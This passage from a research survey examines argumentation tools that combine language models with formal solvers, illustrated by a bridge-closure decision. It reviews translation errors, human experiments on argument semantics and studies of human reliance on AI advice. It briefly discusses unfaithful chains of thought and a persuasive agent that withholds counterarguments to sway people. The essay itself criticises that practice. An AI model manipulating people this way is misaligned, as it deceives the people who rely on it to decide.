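ABDA-NL's formal checks would not reject the mistranslation, because it uses an existing symbol correctly. A less harmful mistranslation would be easier to spot. If the model entered `-high_reading` as an assumption and left the fact in place, the fact would defeat the assumption and the bridge would stay closed, so the officer would see at once that her objection had made no difference.

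Some systems can't record the distinction. Cakar and Kristensson trained models to classify the relation between two statements as support, attack or neither. Their best model reached a macro F1 of 0.81, a score that falls with both missed and false classifications and equals 1 when there are no errors. They chose a form of assumption-based argumentation partly because ASPIC+, which has several kinds of attack, would make classification harder. Their classifier would give "the reading is not high" and "r1 does not apply" the same label, attack.

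### How often translations go wrong

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the ways a translation can fail. A model may add or drop a negation, swap one connective for another, confuse "all" with "some", or reverse a rule. Some of these categories come from a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students, so people make these errors too. When a model translates several statements together, it can also omit one, invent one or contradict itself. In the bridge example, the negation applies to the wrong thing, which is easy to miss because the sentence does contain a "not".

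Deveci and colleagues include translation into ASPIC+ among their twelve tasks, but their overall scores combine all twelve, so they don't give an error rate for translation. The descriptions to translate are also in controlled English, which is tidier than an officer's speech would be. Their marking method is still useful. They count a translation as correct if the solver reaches the same results from it as from the intended knowledge base, even if the entries differ.

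Models have also been tested on translating text into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". In *FOL-Proof* (2026), between 66 and 74 per cent of the models' translations matched the reference on three easier benchmarks, but only 23 per cent did on a harder one. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translated template-like text well but did much worse on problems that people had written. It proposes translating only the passages where the model is confident and leaving the rest in ordinary language. In the bridge example, leaving the officer's objection untranslated would keep a bad entry out of the knowledge base, but the solver could not use the objection until somebody translated it.

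Errors also add up as a knowledge base grows, even when the error rate per sentence is low. *DecompSR* (2025) had GPT-4o translate descriptions of spatial relations into facts for a solver. The answers were about 90 per cent correct for problems with up to ten steps, 60 per cent for 50 steps and 20 per cent for 100 steps. If each step needs one correct translation and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.6 per cent per step would produce the last figure. At that rate, all seven entries for the bridge would be right about 89 per cent of the time, but all 77 in the baseball case only about 29 per cent. This is a rough calculation from one run of an older model.

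Wrong translations don't always lead to wrong answers. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), dropping the assumption of perfect translation lowered the method's result on one dataset from 82 to 73 per cent. An error in an unused entry does no immediate harm, but it stays in the knowledge base until another fact makes it relevant.

In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), giving a model a list of symbols to use raised its translation accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent, even though some of the symbols were irrelevant. ABDA-NL similarly instructs the model to reuse existing symbols. More reasoning before the answer doesn't always help, because models sometimes replaced a correct translation with a wrong one as they reasoned.

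Feedback from a solver helps too. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* reports an average relative improvement of 52 per cent over language models alone, and attributes most of it to letting the model revise its program after seeing the solver's response. But while a solver can detect errors such as a program that doesn't run, it can't detect that the model misunderstood what the officer meant by "don't trust that gauge".

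ABDA-NL's advisory review uses a second model to look for that kind of mismatch. In *FOL-Proof*, the best model-based checker reached a balanced accuracy of only 63.9 per cent on the harder benchmark, where guessing would give 50, and 86 per cent on the easiest one. The models in ABDA-NL may be better than the Qwen, Phi and Mistral models those checkers used, but a review with no notes is still weak evidence that a translation is right.

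### Letting the model propose the arguments

Translation starts from something the officer has said. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, ArgLLM, in which the model supplies the content as well. ArgLLM uses three stages to judge whether a claim is true. First, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, but can decline to write either if it finds no convincing one. It then gives each argument a base score. Finally, the DF-QuAD formula computes the claim's strength, and the system calls the claim true if the strength is above 0.5. A deeper version also generates arguments for and against the first two.

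The claim also needs a base score. In one version it starts at 0.5, so the result depends only on the arguments. In the other, it starts at the model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Freedman and colleagues tested both versions on general knowledge, strategic reasoning and medical questions, using 500 claims from each area, half of them false. The averages below combine 22 results, from seven models on each set plus GPT-4o on the medical set. The ArgLLM rows use the version with two arguments.

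| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o on medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Ask for a confidence score | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Chain of thought | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's estimate | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs about as well as chain of thought. That is fair for the version that starts from the model's estimate, but asking the model directly for a confidence score works about as well too. When the result depends only on the arguments, accuracy is about six points lower on average than when asking directly, and eleven points lower for GPT-4o. ArgLLM's accuracy therefore seems to come largely from the model's own opinion of the claim, which is given without reasons.

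Their opening example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, shows how this happens. The supporting argument, that his works were controversial, scores 0.85. The opposing argument, which begins with the lack of precise historical records, scores 0.70. The claim ends at 0.75, so by the DF-QuAD formula it must have started at about 0.71, and the two arguments raised it by only 0.04. A lack of records is a reason to be unsure about the ban and hardly a reason to deny it, but the graph can represent it only as an attack.

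ArgLLM adds a way to correct the result. In another example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it gave an opposing argument a score of 0.9. A user who saw that the argument rested on a fallacy lowered its score to 0.5, and the system then accepted the claim. Such a correction still requires someone to notice the fallacy. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, but they left tests with people to future work.

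*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to public policy. Its system, OmouAI, lets a user debate a proposal with several simulated people, or personas, partly to counter language models' tendency to agree with the user. A persona can represent an affected group, an expert who argues only from evidence, or a devil's advocate who only attacks. Each has three to five values, a list of the kinds of evidence it accepts, and a description of how cautiously it reasons.

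The system distinguishes claims about how things are, predictions about what the policy would cause, and judgements about what ought to happen. It scores claims and predictions by the evidence the persona finds, and judgements by how well they fit the persona's values. If the bridge were a policy question, a persona for patients across the river could give "ambulances must come first" a high score without claiming that anything about the river had changed. This partly addresses the problem of scores that mix different things, although the solver still combines all the scores in the same formula.

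When the user writes an argument, the model restates it and proposes which existing argument it supports or attacks. The user confirms or changes this link before the argument enters the graph, and rates their confidence on a five-point scale. The solver then computes the strength of the proposal and its effect on goals the user chose at the start, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The user can switch between DF-QuAD and other formulas, which helps show whether the verdict depends on the formula.

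Vasileiou and colleagues write that a user's change always moves the verdict in the direction the user intends. This is too strong for DF-QuAD, because Freedman and colleagues prove only that the verdict never moves in the wrong direction, and it might stay the same. Vasileiou and colleagues report no study with users, and warn that the arguments reflect the biases of the underlying models. Several personas based on one model may disagree about values and still overlook the same fact.

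### Recognising what kind of argument it is

A model that proposes objections has to identify the scheme of the argument it is objecting to, because the critical questions depend on the scheme. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) tested how well seven models could sort 686 arguments from an online debating site into seven schemes. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 65 per cent correctly. On a set of four schemes, the best accuracy was 72 per cent for arguments written by people, while two models correctly classified every argument written by other language models.

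The machine-written arguments were easier because they spelled out every premise and often named the scheme, with phrases such as "is an expert in". People usually leave these details out, so a system tested only on generated arguments could look ready for use but fail with the officer.

Some of the errors reflect the difficulty of the task. People agree only moderately when they classify the same arguments. *LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude did about as well as human annotators on Swedish texts. The tested models are also no longer the strongest available.

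The mistakes could still affect which objections come up. Arguments from expert opinion were among the most often misclassified, and the argument from the gauge has a similar form. If a model classifies it as an argument from cause to effect, the objections it generates may cover whether high water really leads to floods but not whether the gauge works. The officer might then never hear about the missed service. A model can also identify an argument from expert opinion without detecting that the expert is unqualified. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) warns that tests meant to measure whether a model detects such flaws often measure whether it recognises the scheme instead.

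### What a structured argument explains

Supporters of these systems claim that their explanations are faithful, meaning that an explanation gives the real reasons for a result. The claim rests on three premises:

1. The solver computes its result only from the knowledge base and a fixed procedure.
2. The explanation shows the entries that led to the result and how the solver combined them.
3. If somebody changes one of those entries, the solver uses the changed entry when it recomputes.

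The explanation therefore gives the real reasons for the solver's result. The premises are easy to check in a small case like the bridge, where the officer can repeat the calculation on paper.

Even so, the explanation may not give the real reasons for the agent's advice. It does so only if nothing outside the knowledge base influenced the advice, which isn't the case if a language model chose the entries. Suppose the model's training data contained many stories about officials whom the public criticised for closing bridges unnecessarily, and as a result it never proposed a rule for acting under doubt. The solver would keep the bridge open in state (c) and correctly explain why, but the explanation would not mention those stories or the missing rule. The same problem affects scores, such as the 0.85 in the Kepler example.

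Asking the model why it left something out doesn't settle the question, because its answer would also be generated text. Dejl and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues which found that chains of thought omit factors that affect the answer. Freedman and colleagues cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues for the related point that the steps in a chain need not follow from one another or lead to the final answer. These findings are a good reason to let a solver produce the result, and also to doubt a model's account of how it chose the solver's premises.

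One reply is that the officer doesn't need to know why the model proposed a premise if she can check whether it is true. People often accept a fact from a biased colleague after looking it up. The source links that Vasileiou and colleagues propose in their position paper would help her do this. For example, a link to the maintenance log would let her confirm the missed service in seconds. This answers the worry about invented premises but not the one about omissions, because the links only help her check arguments the model has proposed.

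Using several models can reduce omissions. Vasileiou and colleagues describe MArgE, which combines arguments from different language models to limit the effect of any one model's fabrications. Suppose each of three models had a 30 per cent chance of omitting the gauge's service record. If their errors were independent, all three would omit it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same omissions, and all three would omit the service record if nobody gave them the log. Using more models also produces more arguments for the officer to read.

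Human review is the last safeguard, and it works best for entries a person can judge on sight. The officer can read seven sentences about the bridge and see that "the gauge does not read above the alert level" is wrong. She is much less likely to notice a missing fact unless she already knows it. The agent could help by listing every document it has read and marking those that led to no entry. If the maintenance log is marked, she can open it and decide whether it matters.

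## Whether people judge arguments as the formalism does

The officer and the agent could agree on every entry in the knowledge base and still disagree about what follows from it. She could then misunderstand what the agent means when it tells her that the solver "accepts" a conclusion. Several research groups have studied this by giving people short arguments in everyday language and comparing their judgements with the formal results.

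### When an objection fails

Researchers have studied reinstatement more than any other pattern. It occurs in state (c) of the bridge example, where the flood argument defeats the ambulance argument, but the missed service defeats the flood argument. The solver therefore accepts the ambulance argument, as it would if nobody had mentioned a flood.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether defeating an objection restores people's confidence in the original argument. They approached 20 people in Dubai. In one example, the argument was that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. The objection was that the battery is new today, so it works. The reply was that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. People rated the first argument's conclusion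 from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six such examples, the average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. The reply restored about 63 per cent of the lost confidence, whereas a solver would restore the original label completely.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people set their own doubts aside for the sake of the experiment, until an objection from the experimenter brings those doubts back. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this explanation in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruiting 130 people for each of three experiments. The first repeated the original design and found a similar gap, with ratings of 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the reply. The other two varied the design, and neither supported the explanation. The second experiment presented all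 three arguments at once, so that no objection came as a surprise, but the rating was no higher (5.12). In the third, people first read the general rules behind the arguments, and their ratings were higher throughout but still fell by a similar amount.

A check in the original study suggests a simpler explanation. Another 18 people rated the objections themselves, giving them 5.1 alone and 4.1 after the reply, on a scale where 4 means "as false as true". The replies therefore left the objections roughly undecided, whereas the solver would have rejected them. If people still half believed an objection, they had good reason not to return to their original confidence.

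The replies may have been weak because people saw the conflict as mutual. If the garage was closed, nobody changed the battery there, but if somebody did change it, perhaps the garage was open. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that ASPIC+ can also represent the example this way, and that the first argument then isn't accepted outright. If so, the mismatch would come from how the experimenters translated the example into a graph, and people might be following the formalism.

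### Which attacks people see

Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, avoided this problem by asking people to draw the attacks themselves. The researchers gave 130 students sets of three to five arguments. Each student drew arrows between the arguments to mark the attacks, discussed them in a small group and then made a final drawing. The students drew 64 per cent of the attacks that the theory predicted before the discussion and 80 per cent after it. Where the theory predicted no attack, they left out the arrow about 80 per cent of the time, both before and after.

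An officer working alone could therefore miss about a third of the attacks in a written discussion. She might miss more in practice, because Guillaume and colleagues chose arguments on which people in earlier studies had mostly agreed with the theory. A tool can help by listing each attack in words and having her confirm any that a language model has inferred.

The direction of an attack was also a problem in an earlier study by Rosenfeld and Kraus. One speaker says "we" should buy an SUV because it is the right choice, and another says it is too expensive. Rosenfeld and Kraus treated the second argument as attacking the first but not the reverse, and found that people's judgements didn't follow the formal semantics. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reply that people could take these as arguments with opposite conclusions, which would attack each other. The rules about floods and ambulances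 conflict in the same way.

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked people to judge two dialogues in five stages, saying how far they agreed with each statement and how the statements were related. People often saw different relations from the intended ones, and some thought two statements were connected but weren't sure how. They also saw some statements as supporting others, which a framework with only attacks could not represent. Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory and its results as indicative.

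The evidence on unrestricted rebut, which lets people attack the conclusion of a strict rule, is thinner. *Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal* (2020) describes how researchers often compare restricted and unrestricted rebut by the rationality postulates they satisfy. Bowers and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Yu, Xu and Liao that found unrestricted rebut closer to how people evaluate arguments, but they give only this conclusion, not the number of participants or the size of the difference. None of the other experiments described here compares the two kinds of rebut directly.

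Caminada's example, in which Mary objects that Bob can't afford both conferences, would make a good test. Participants could choose which of John's claims her reply attacks. Only unrestricted rebut allows her to attack the claim that Bob will attend both. If most people chose that claim, it would be good evidence for ABDA-NL's use of unrestricted rebut.

### Which semantics fits best

People may also agree on the attacks but disagree about which arguments survive them. In one example from Guillaume and colleagues, a 1972 encyclopedia says that amylase is an enzyme, and a 2006 article denies it. Two studies from 2011 correct the article, but one says the enzyme is biologically active and the other says it is inactive. Grounded semantics leaves everything undecided because the two studies attack each other. Preferred semantics accepts the encyclopedia's argument because accepting either study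 defeats the article.

Most of the 60 students who judged examples with this structure answered as preferred semantics predicts, accepting the first argument, rejecting the second and leaving the other two undecided. But amylase really is an enzyme, and the two studies agree on that point, so some students may have accepted the first argument for reasons outside the graph. Their instructions were to ignore what they knew, which is hard to do. Rahwan and colleagues had found a similar result with 47 people, whose confidence recovered about as well after two conflicting replies as after one.

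Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, used an invented story to keep outside knowledge from affecting students' judgments. The 61 students looked for treasure on an imaginary island using reports from islanders, some of whom called others untrustworthy. The study used twelve sets of arguments, 60 arguments in all, and each student judged six sets. The students also saw a diagram of the attacks between the arguments, and discussed each set in a group before giving a final answer.

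The table shows how often three semantics predicted the students' answers. The last column covers 27 students who gave mostly consistent answers, including at least one consistent answer that departed from grounded semantics.

| Semantics | All 61 students | The 27 students |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |

CF2 semantics gives definite answers in some cases where preferred semantics doesn't. Suppose three colleagues each phone the officer to say the gauge is broken. The first also says the second is unreliable, the second says the third is, and the third says the first is. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all three reports and the argument for a flood undecided. CF2 allows her to believe any one of the three reports. Since they all say the gauge is broken, CF2 rejects the flood argument whichever one she believes.

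The students' agreement with grounded semantics doesn't show that people reason by the grounded procedure. Grounded semantics labels 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so ticking "undecided" every time would match 80 per cent of its labels, more than the students matched. Cramer and Guillaume recognise that many students may have chosen "undecided" whenever they had any doubt, which is a sensible way to handle confusing reports. The experiment gives better evidence for CF2, although CF2 did worse than preferred semantics on a set where six arguments attacked one another in a ring.

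In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) then combined such findings with formal principles to design a new semantics. They introduced two new principles, showed that no existing semantics satisfies both, and proved that theirs does.

### Knowledge, degrees and errors

People can disagree with a solver because they know things the knowledge base omits, believe things to different degrees, or make mistakes. A tool should respond differently to each of these causes.

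Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, give examples of how background knowledge affects people's judgments of arguments. They recruited 161 people online and gave each of them one of eight short texts. In one, a politician says that a region would be poorer if it became independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that it would not. The formal system accepts the expert's claim. In a longer version, a moderator mentions newer research that conflicts with the document, and the formal answer becomes undecided. The other texts covered weather, a used car and a romance.

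| Subject | Share who gave the formal answer: short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |
| All | 62% | 48% |

The short texts about weather, the car and romance have the same logical form, so the formalism treats them identically. But one reader left the weather question undecided because "all weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate". A solver could take this extra argument into account if somebody added it. Each short text had only about 20 readers, so the differences between them could be due to chance. In the longer romance text, 48 per cent sided with the first speaker. Cerutti and colleagues can't tell whether this was because of the subject or because the new argument attacked in a different way from those in the other texts.

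The short romance text has a problem that is missing from the table. Most readers gave the formal answer, which depends on the second speaker being more trustworthy than the first. But their median agreement that he was more trustworthy was only 2 out of 7, compared with 6.5 for the car. Many seem to have reached the expected conclusion without the premise that the formal system used. At the bridge, the officer might agree with the agent that it should be closed but for a different reason, and the difference would show only when the facts changed. It would be safer for the agent to ask which premise she relies on, not only whether she agrees.

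Asking may not be enough, because Polberg and Hunter found that people use personal knowledge they don't necessarily reveal. The DR-Arg dialogues of Vasileiou and colleagues could bring out some of this knowledge, but not degrees of belief.

Polberg and Hunter illustrate degrees with a mother who doesn't want her eight-year-old daughter to sleep at a friend's house, but objects far more to her going alone to a heavy metal concert. Both arguments could get the label "rejected". A QBAF can represent the difference, but its scores won't necessarily match people's ratings. For example, if we convert the averages from Rahwan and colleagues to a scale from 0 to 1, the first argument starts at 0.82 and the objection at 0.68. DF-QuAD gives

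0.82 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.26

for the first argument after the objection. This is about 2.6 on the original scale, whereas people gave it 4.0. After the reply lowers the objection to 0.52, the formula gives 0.39, or about 3.4, whereas people gave 5.2. The formula predicts a partial recovery, as the experiment found, but both scores are much too low. The comparison is rough, because different people rated the objections and there are other ways to convert the scale.

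Some researchers cite the partial recovery as support for the principle that an argument with no attackers is better than one with attackers, even if other arguments defeat those attackers. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think this inference goes too far. The experiments compared each argument only with itself, before and after an objection, but the principle also applies to comparisons between different arguments. An argument that has survived ten objections could deserve more confidence than one that nobody has examined.

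To find errors, researchers need a test that doesn't assume one semantics is right. Cramer and Guillaume count a judgement as incoherent if it conflicts with the person's other judgements under every semantics they compared, such as accepting both an argument and its attacker. About 13 per cent of answers were incoherent, even though people had seen the diagram and discussed the arguments. Twelve of the 61 students answered incoherently more than 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task.

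Language models make mistakes too, but *ArgGYM* compared their answers with a solver's, so it can't show whether they make the same mistakes as people. Whether they do would matter for a tool in which a model checks the officer's reasoning, because a model that shared her mistakes would be unlikely to catch them.

### Changing the formalism or correcting people

Rahwan and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too much on their own intuitions when choosing a semantics, and that experiments should inform the choice. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* adds that AI must take account of how people argue to interact with them meaningfully. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that what people do doesn't settle what they should do. People reason badly about probabilities, for example, but nobody concludes that probability theory is wrong. Bezou Vrakatseli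 and colleagues accept a weaker role for experiments, which is to test whether people can understand and follow a standard. I think this is the right role in a tool for joint decisions, since the officer needs rules she can use but gains nothing if the solver copies her mistakes.

Fitting the formalism to people's judgements can also remove its formal guarantees. Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2 violates closure in systems such as ASPIC+, so a solver using it could accept the premises of a strict rule but not its conclusion. People seem to prefer unrestricted rebut, and in simple cases their judgements fit preferred semantics better than grounded semantics. But Caminada's guarantees for unrestricted rebut hold only with grounded semantics, so a tool that followed people on both points would lose those guarantees.

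ABDA-NL's combination of unrestricted rebut and grounded semantics is a reasonable compromise because people can raise objections in the way that seems natural to them and the solver still gives a cautious, consistent result. The tool could also show when preferred semantics gives a different answer. In the enzyme example, it could show that the conclusion is undecided under grounded semantics but holds whichever study is right.

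Knowledge of how people judge arguments can also help an agent manipulate people. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that persuasive agents may do better not to mention an objection, even one they can answer, because hearing it lowers people's confidence. In state (c), an agent arguing that the bridge should be open would therefore leave out the flood argument. This may persuade people, but it breaks the rule that an agent in a joint decision should disclose the counterarguments it has.

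When the officer disagrees with the solver, the agent should ask for her reason before correcting her. Suppose she still feels uneasy about leaving the bridge open in state (c). If she has seen water near the deck, the knowledge base lacks an argument. If she thinks an unserviced gauge is still probably right, the knowledge base lacks r5, the rule for acting under doubt. But if she accepts that r1 does not apply and still treats the gauge's reading as proof of a flood, the agent should show her that the two judgements conflict.

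## Whether people decide better than with a recommendation

Some advantages of structured argumentation follow from how it works and don't need an experiment to establish them. Unlike a bare recommendation, it lets the officer trace a conclusion to its premises, object to a particular entry and leave a record of why she made her decision.

She could have all these advantages and still decide worse than an officer who followed the agent's advice. She might overlook a false premise, mistakenly change a true one or run out of time. Only experiments can show how editable arguments affect accuracy, reliance, time and effort. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text, and not exchanges over many turns. The DR-Arg study measured understanding, and the experiments on reinstatement measured confidence in single arguments,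 but neither included a decision that participants could get right or wrong.

### How accuracy can rise while reliance gets worse

Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose officers decide 100 invented cases with two options each, and the agent is right in 80 of them. One group gets only a recommendation and another gets an argument. The last column shows what would happen if officers always followed the agent.

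| | Bare recommendation | Argument | Always following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right (80 cases): officers follow | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | 80 (100%) |
| Agent wrong (20 cases): officers override | 15 (75%) | 5 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 75 | 81 | 80 |
| Average of the two rates | 75% | 60% | 50% |

Adding the argument to the recommendation raises officers' accuracy from 75 to 81 per cent, but they catch only a quarter of the agent's errors instead of three quarters. Most of the improvement comes from officers deferring more often to an agent that is usually right. If an unusual storm made the agent right only half the time, the same habits would give 60 per cent accuracy with the argument and 75 per cent with the recommendation alone.

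A study should therefore report the two rates separately and consider how much harm each error does. With the illustrative losses used earlier for the bridge, leaving it open in a flood does as much harm as twenty unnecessary closures.

### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combining the two helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better.

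Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). An officer could therefore decide better with an agent than without one, but still worse than the agent would alone.

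People improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The improvement is also measured against working without AI, so it doesn't show how much an explanation adds to a recommendation. The same caution applies to their finding that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding would fit a division of labour in which the agent gathers evidence and the officer ranks the values.

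### Graphs compared with text

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use a language model's reasoning better when they see it as an argument graph. The system, Graphionale, draws premises, intermediate conclusions and the final answer as boxes, joined by lines that show support or objection. Each box contains a few words and shows the full sentence when the user points at it. Users can also hide branches. The study compared the graph with a text version generated from it, which had the same content under headings and bullet points, so the comparison isolates the effect of the format.

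Each of the 204 participants saw one format and one type of question, either verbal or visual. The verbal questions were logic puzzles in which people might, for example, work out from a timetable when somebody could have gone to the park. In the visual questions, people chose the figure that completed a pattern. Everyone answered five easy and ten hard questions, first alone and then after seeing the model's reasoning. For five of the fifteen questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

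Wang and colleagues used four measures:

- Over-trust is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people followed.
- Under-trust is the share of its right answers that people rejected.
- Error correction is the share of its wrong answers for which people found the right answer.
- Appropriate trust is the share of all questions on which people accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

The table gives the result for graphs minus the result for text, in percentage points. A dash means that they report no significant difference.

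| Measure | Verbal, all questions | Verbal, hard questions | Visual, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | −19.9 | – |
| Under-trust | – | – | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Appropriate trust | – | +5.7 (p = 0.064) | −16.5 |

Graphs helped people catch errors in hard verbal puzzles but made no reliable difference in easy ones. They did harm in visual puzzles, both easy and hard.

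Wang and colleagues don't report overall accuracy, but their measures allow a rough estimate. When the AI is wrong, the rate of error correction equals accuracy. When the AI is right, people are correct unless they reject its answer. In the visual puzzles, graphs therefore lowered accuracy in both situations, by about 20 points overall. In the verbal puzzles, graphs raised accuracy by 12.7 points where the AI was wrong. Where it was right, the statistical model implies a fall of about 3 points, which they don't report as significant. Since the AI was wrong on a third of the questions, these changes together would raise overall accuracy by only 2 or 3 points. The gain could disappear if the AI were wrong less often.

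People's ratings, on seven-point scales, went in the opposite direction. For verbal puzzles, they rated graphs 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction and 0.53 higher for mental load. For visual puzzles, they rated graphs 0.74 higher for satisfaction and 0.99 higher for engagement, but also 0.94 higher for mental load. They also spent less time on the visual graphs, about 28 seconds per question compared with 37 for text. An emergency service that chose the format its officers preferred could easily end up with the worse one.

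A likely reason for the difference is that people can check each step in a verbal puzzle against the question. Wang and colleagues found that, in the model's reasoning for wrong answers, half of the examples drew an incorrect conclusion from valid evidence and 43 per cent contained false or invented evidence. The reasoning for right answers had almost none of these errors, so a careful reader could use them to spot wrong answers. In a visual puzzle, people had to remember the figures while reading sentences about them, and many asked for highlighting on the images. The bridge argument is mostly verbal, but if a premise comes from a camera pointed at the river, the tool should show the picture next to the premise.

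The benefit also seemed to depend on how much people enjoy thinking hard. Verbal graphs reduced over-trust by 19.5 points among participants who scored high on this trait, but these participants also became more likely to reject right answers. The others showed no reliable change in over-trust. Even an analytical officer may not have the energy for this kind of checking at the end of a long shift.

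Participants in this experiment could read the graphs but not edit them, so they couldn't add an exception and have a solver recompute the answer. Wang and colleagues leave editable graphs to future work. The puzzles also had one right answer each, whereas the bridge decision depends partly on values. The experiment is a good reason to set out verbal arguments step by step, but the effect of editing them is still unknown.

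### Explanations, evidence and discussion

In *GRAPHIONALE*, everyone saw some form of reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) also included people who saw a prediction without an explanation. Its 320 participants each made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of details about the person. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

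The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People followed it significantly more with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with the persuasive version was just short of significance, and extremely persuasive language did not raise reliance further. In an exploratory analysis, people's reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

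Response times were longest with the extremely persuasive explanations. For everyone who saw an explanation, Marusich and colleagues began timing only after the whole text had appeared, so the total time was longer than the recorded time. An officer who has to decide tonight would need to allow for that extra reading time.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) let people inspect the sources behind an AI's advice. Its 208 participants each judged eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. It was wrong about half of the claims. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents without leaving the page, and then chose whether to use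 the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. All three groups relied on the AI appropriately between 68 and 70 per cent of the time, where refusing incorrect advice counts as appropriate. The officer may not always be able to do more research, so she could find it harder to refuse bad advice than these participants did.

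Warren and colleagues report that 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28 per cent of participants in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. This suggests that the bridge's maintenance log should be inside the tool, next to the premise that depends on it. However, every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions.

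People also seemed to rely on explanations in place of some of their own checking. Of those who received no explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that received one. Checking less did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation left out important evidence.

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a joint decision. They asked people who had been admitted to a graduate programme to predict an applicant's chance of getting an offer. One group worked alone, and another used a conventional assistant that explained its predictions. A third group used Deliberative AI, where the person and the AI each judge how much each aspect of the application, such as research ability, affects the applicant's chances. They then discuss the aspects they disagree on, and either can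 change their estimate. A specialised model makes the AI's predictions, and a language model handles the conversation.

People made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately with Deliberative AI than with the conventional assistant. Ma and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they chose applicants whom both people and the AI judged correctly only about 50 to 55 per cent of the time. They think deliberation may be unnecessary when either the person or the AI is already very good at the task.

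The design also lets people state their opinions in detail, defend them and influence the AI's estimate, so it is unclear which of these changes helps. Influence over the estimate is the closest to contestation, but a mistaken officer could persuade the agent to abandon a correct view. A structured system would at least record her reason.

### Whether an argument is cheaper to check

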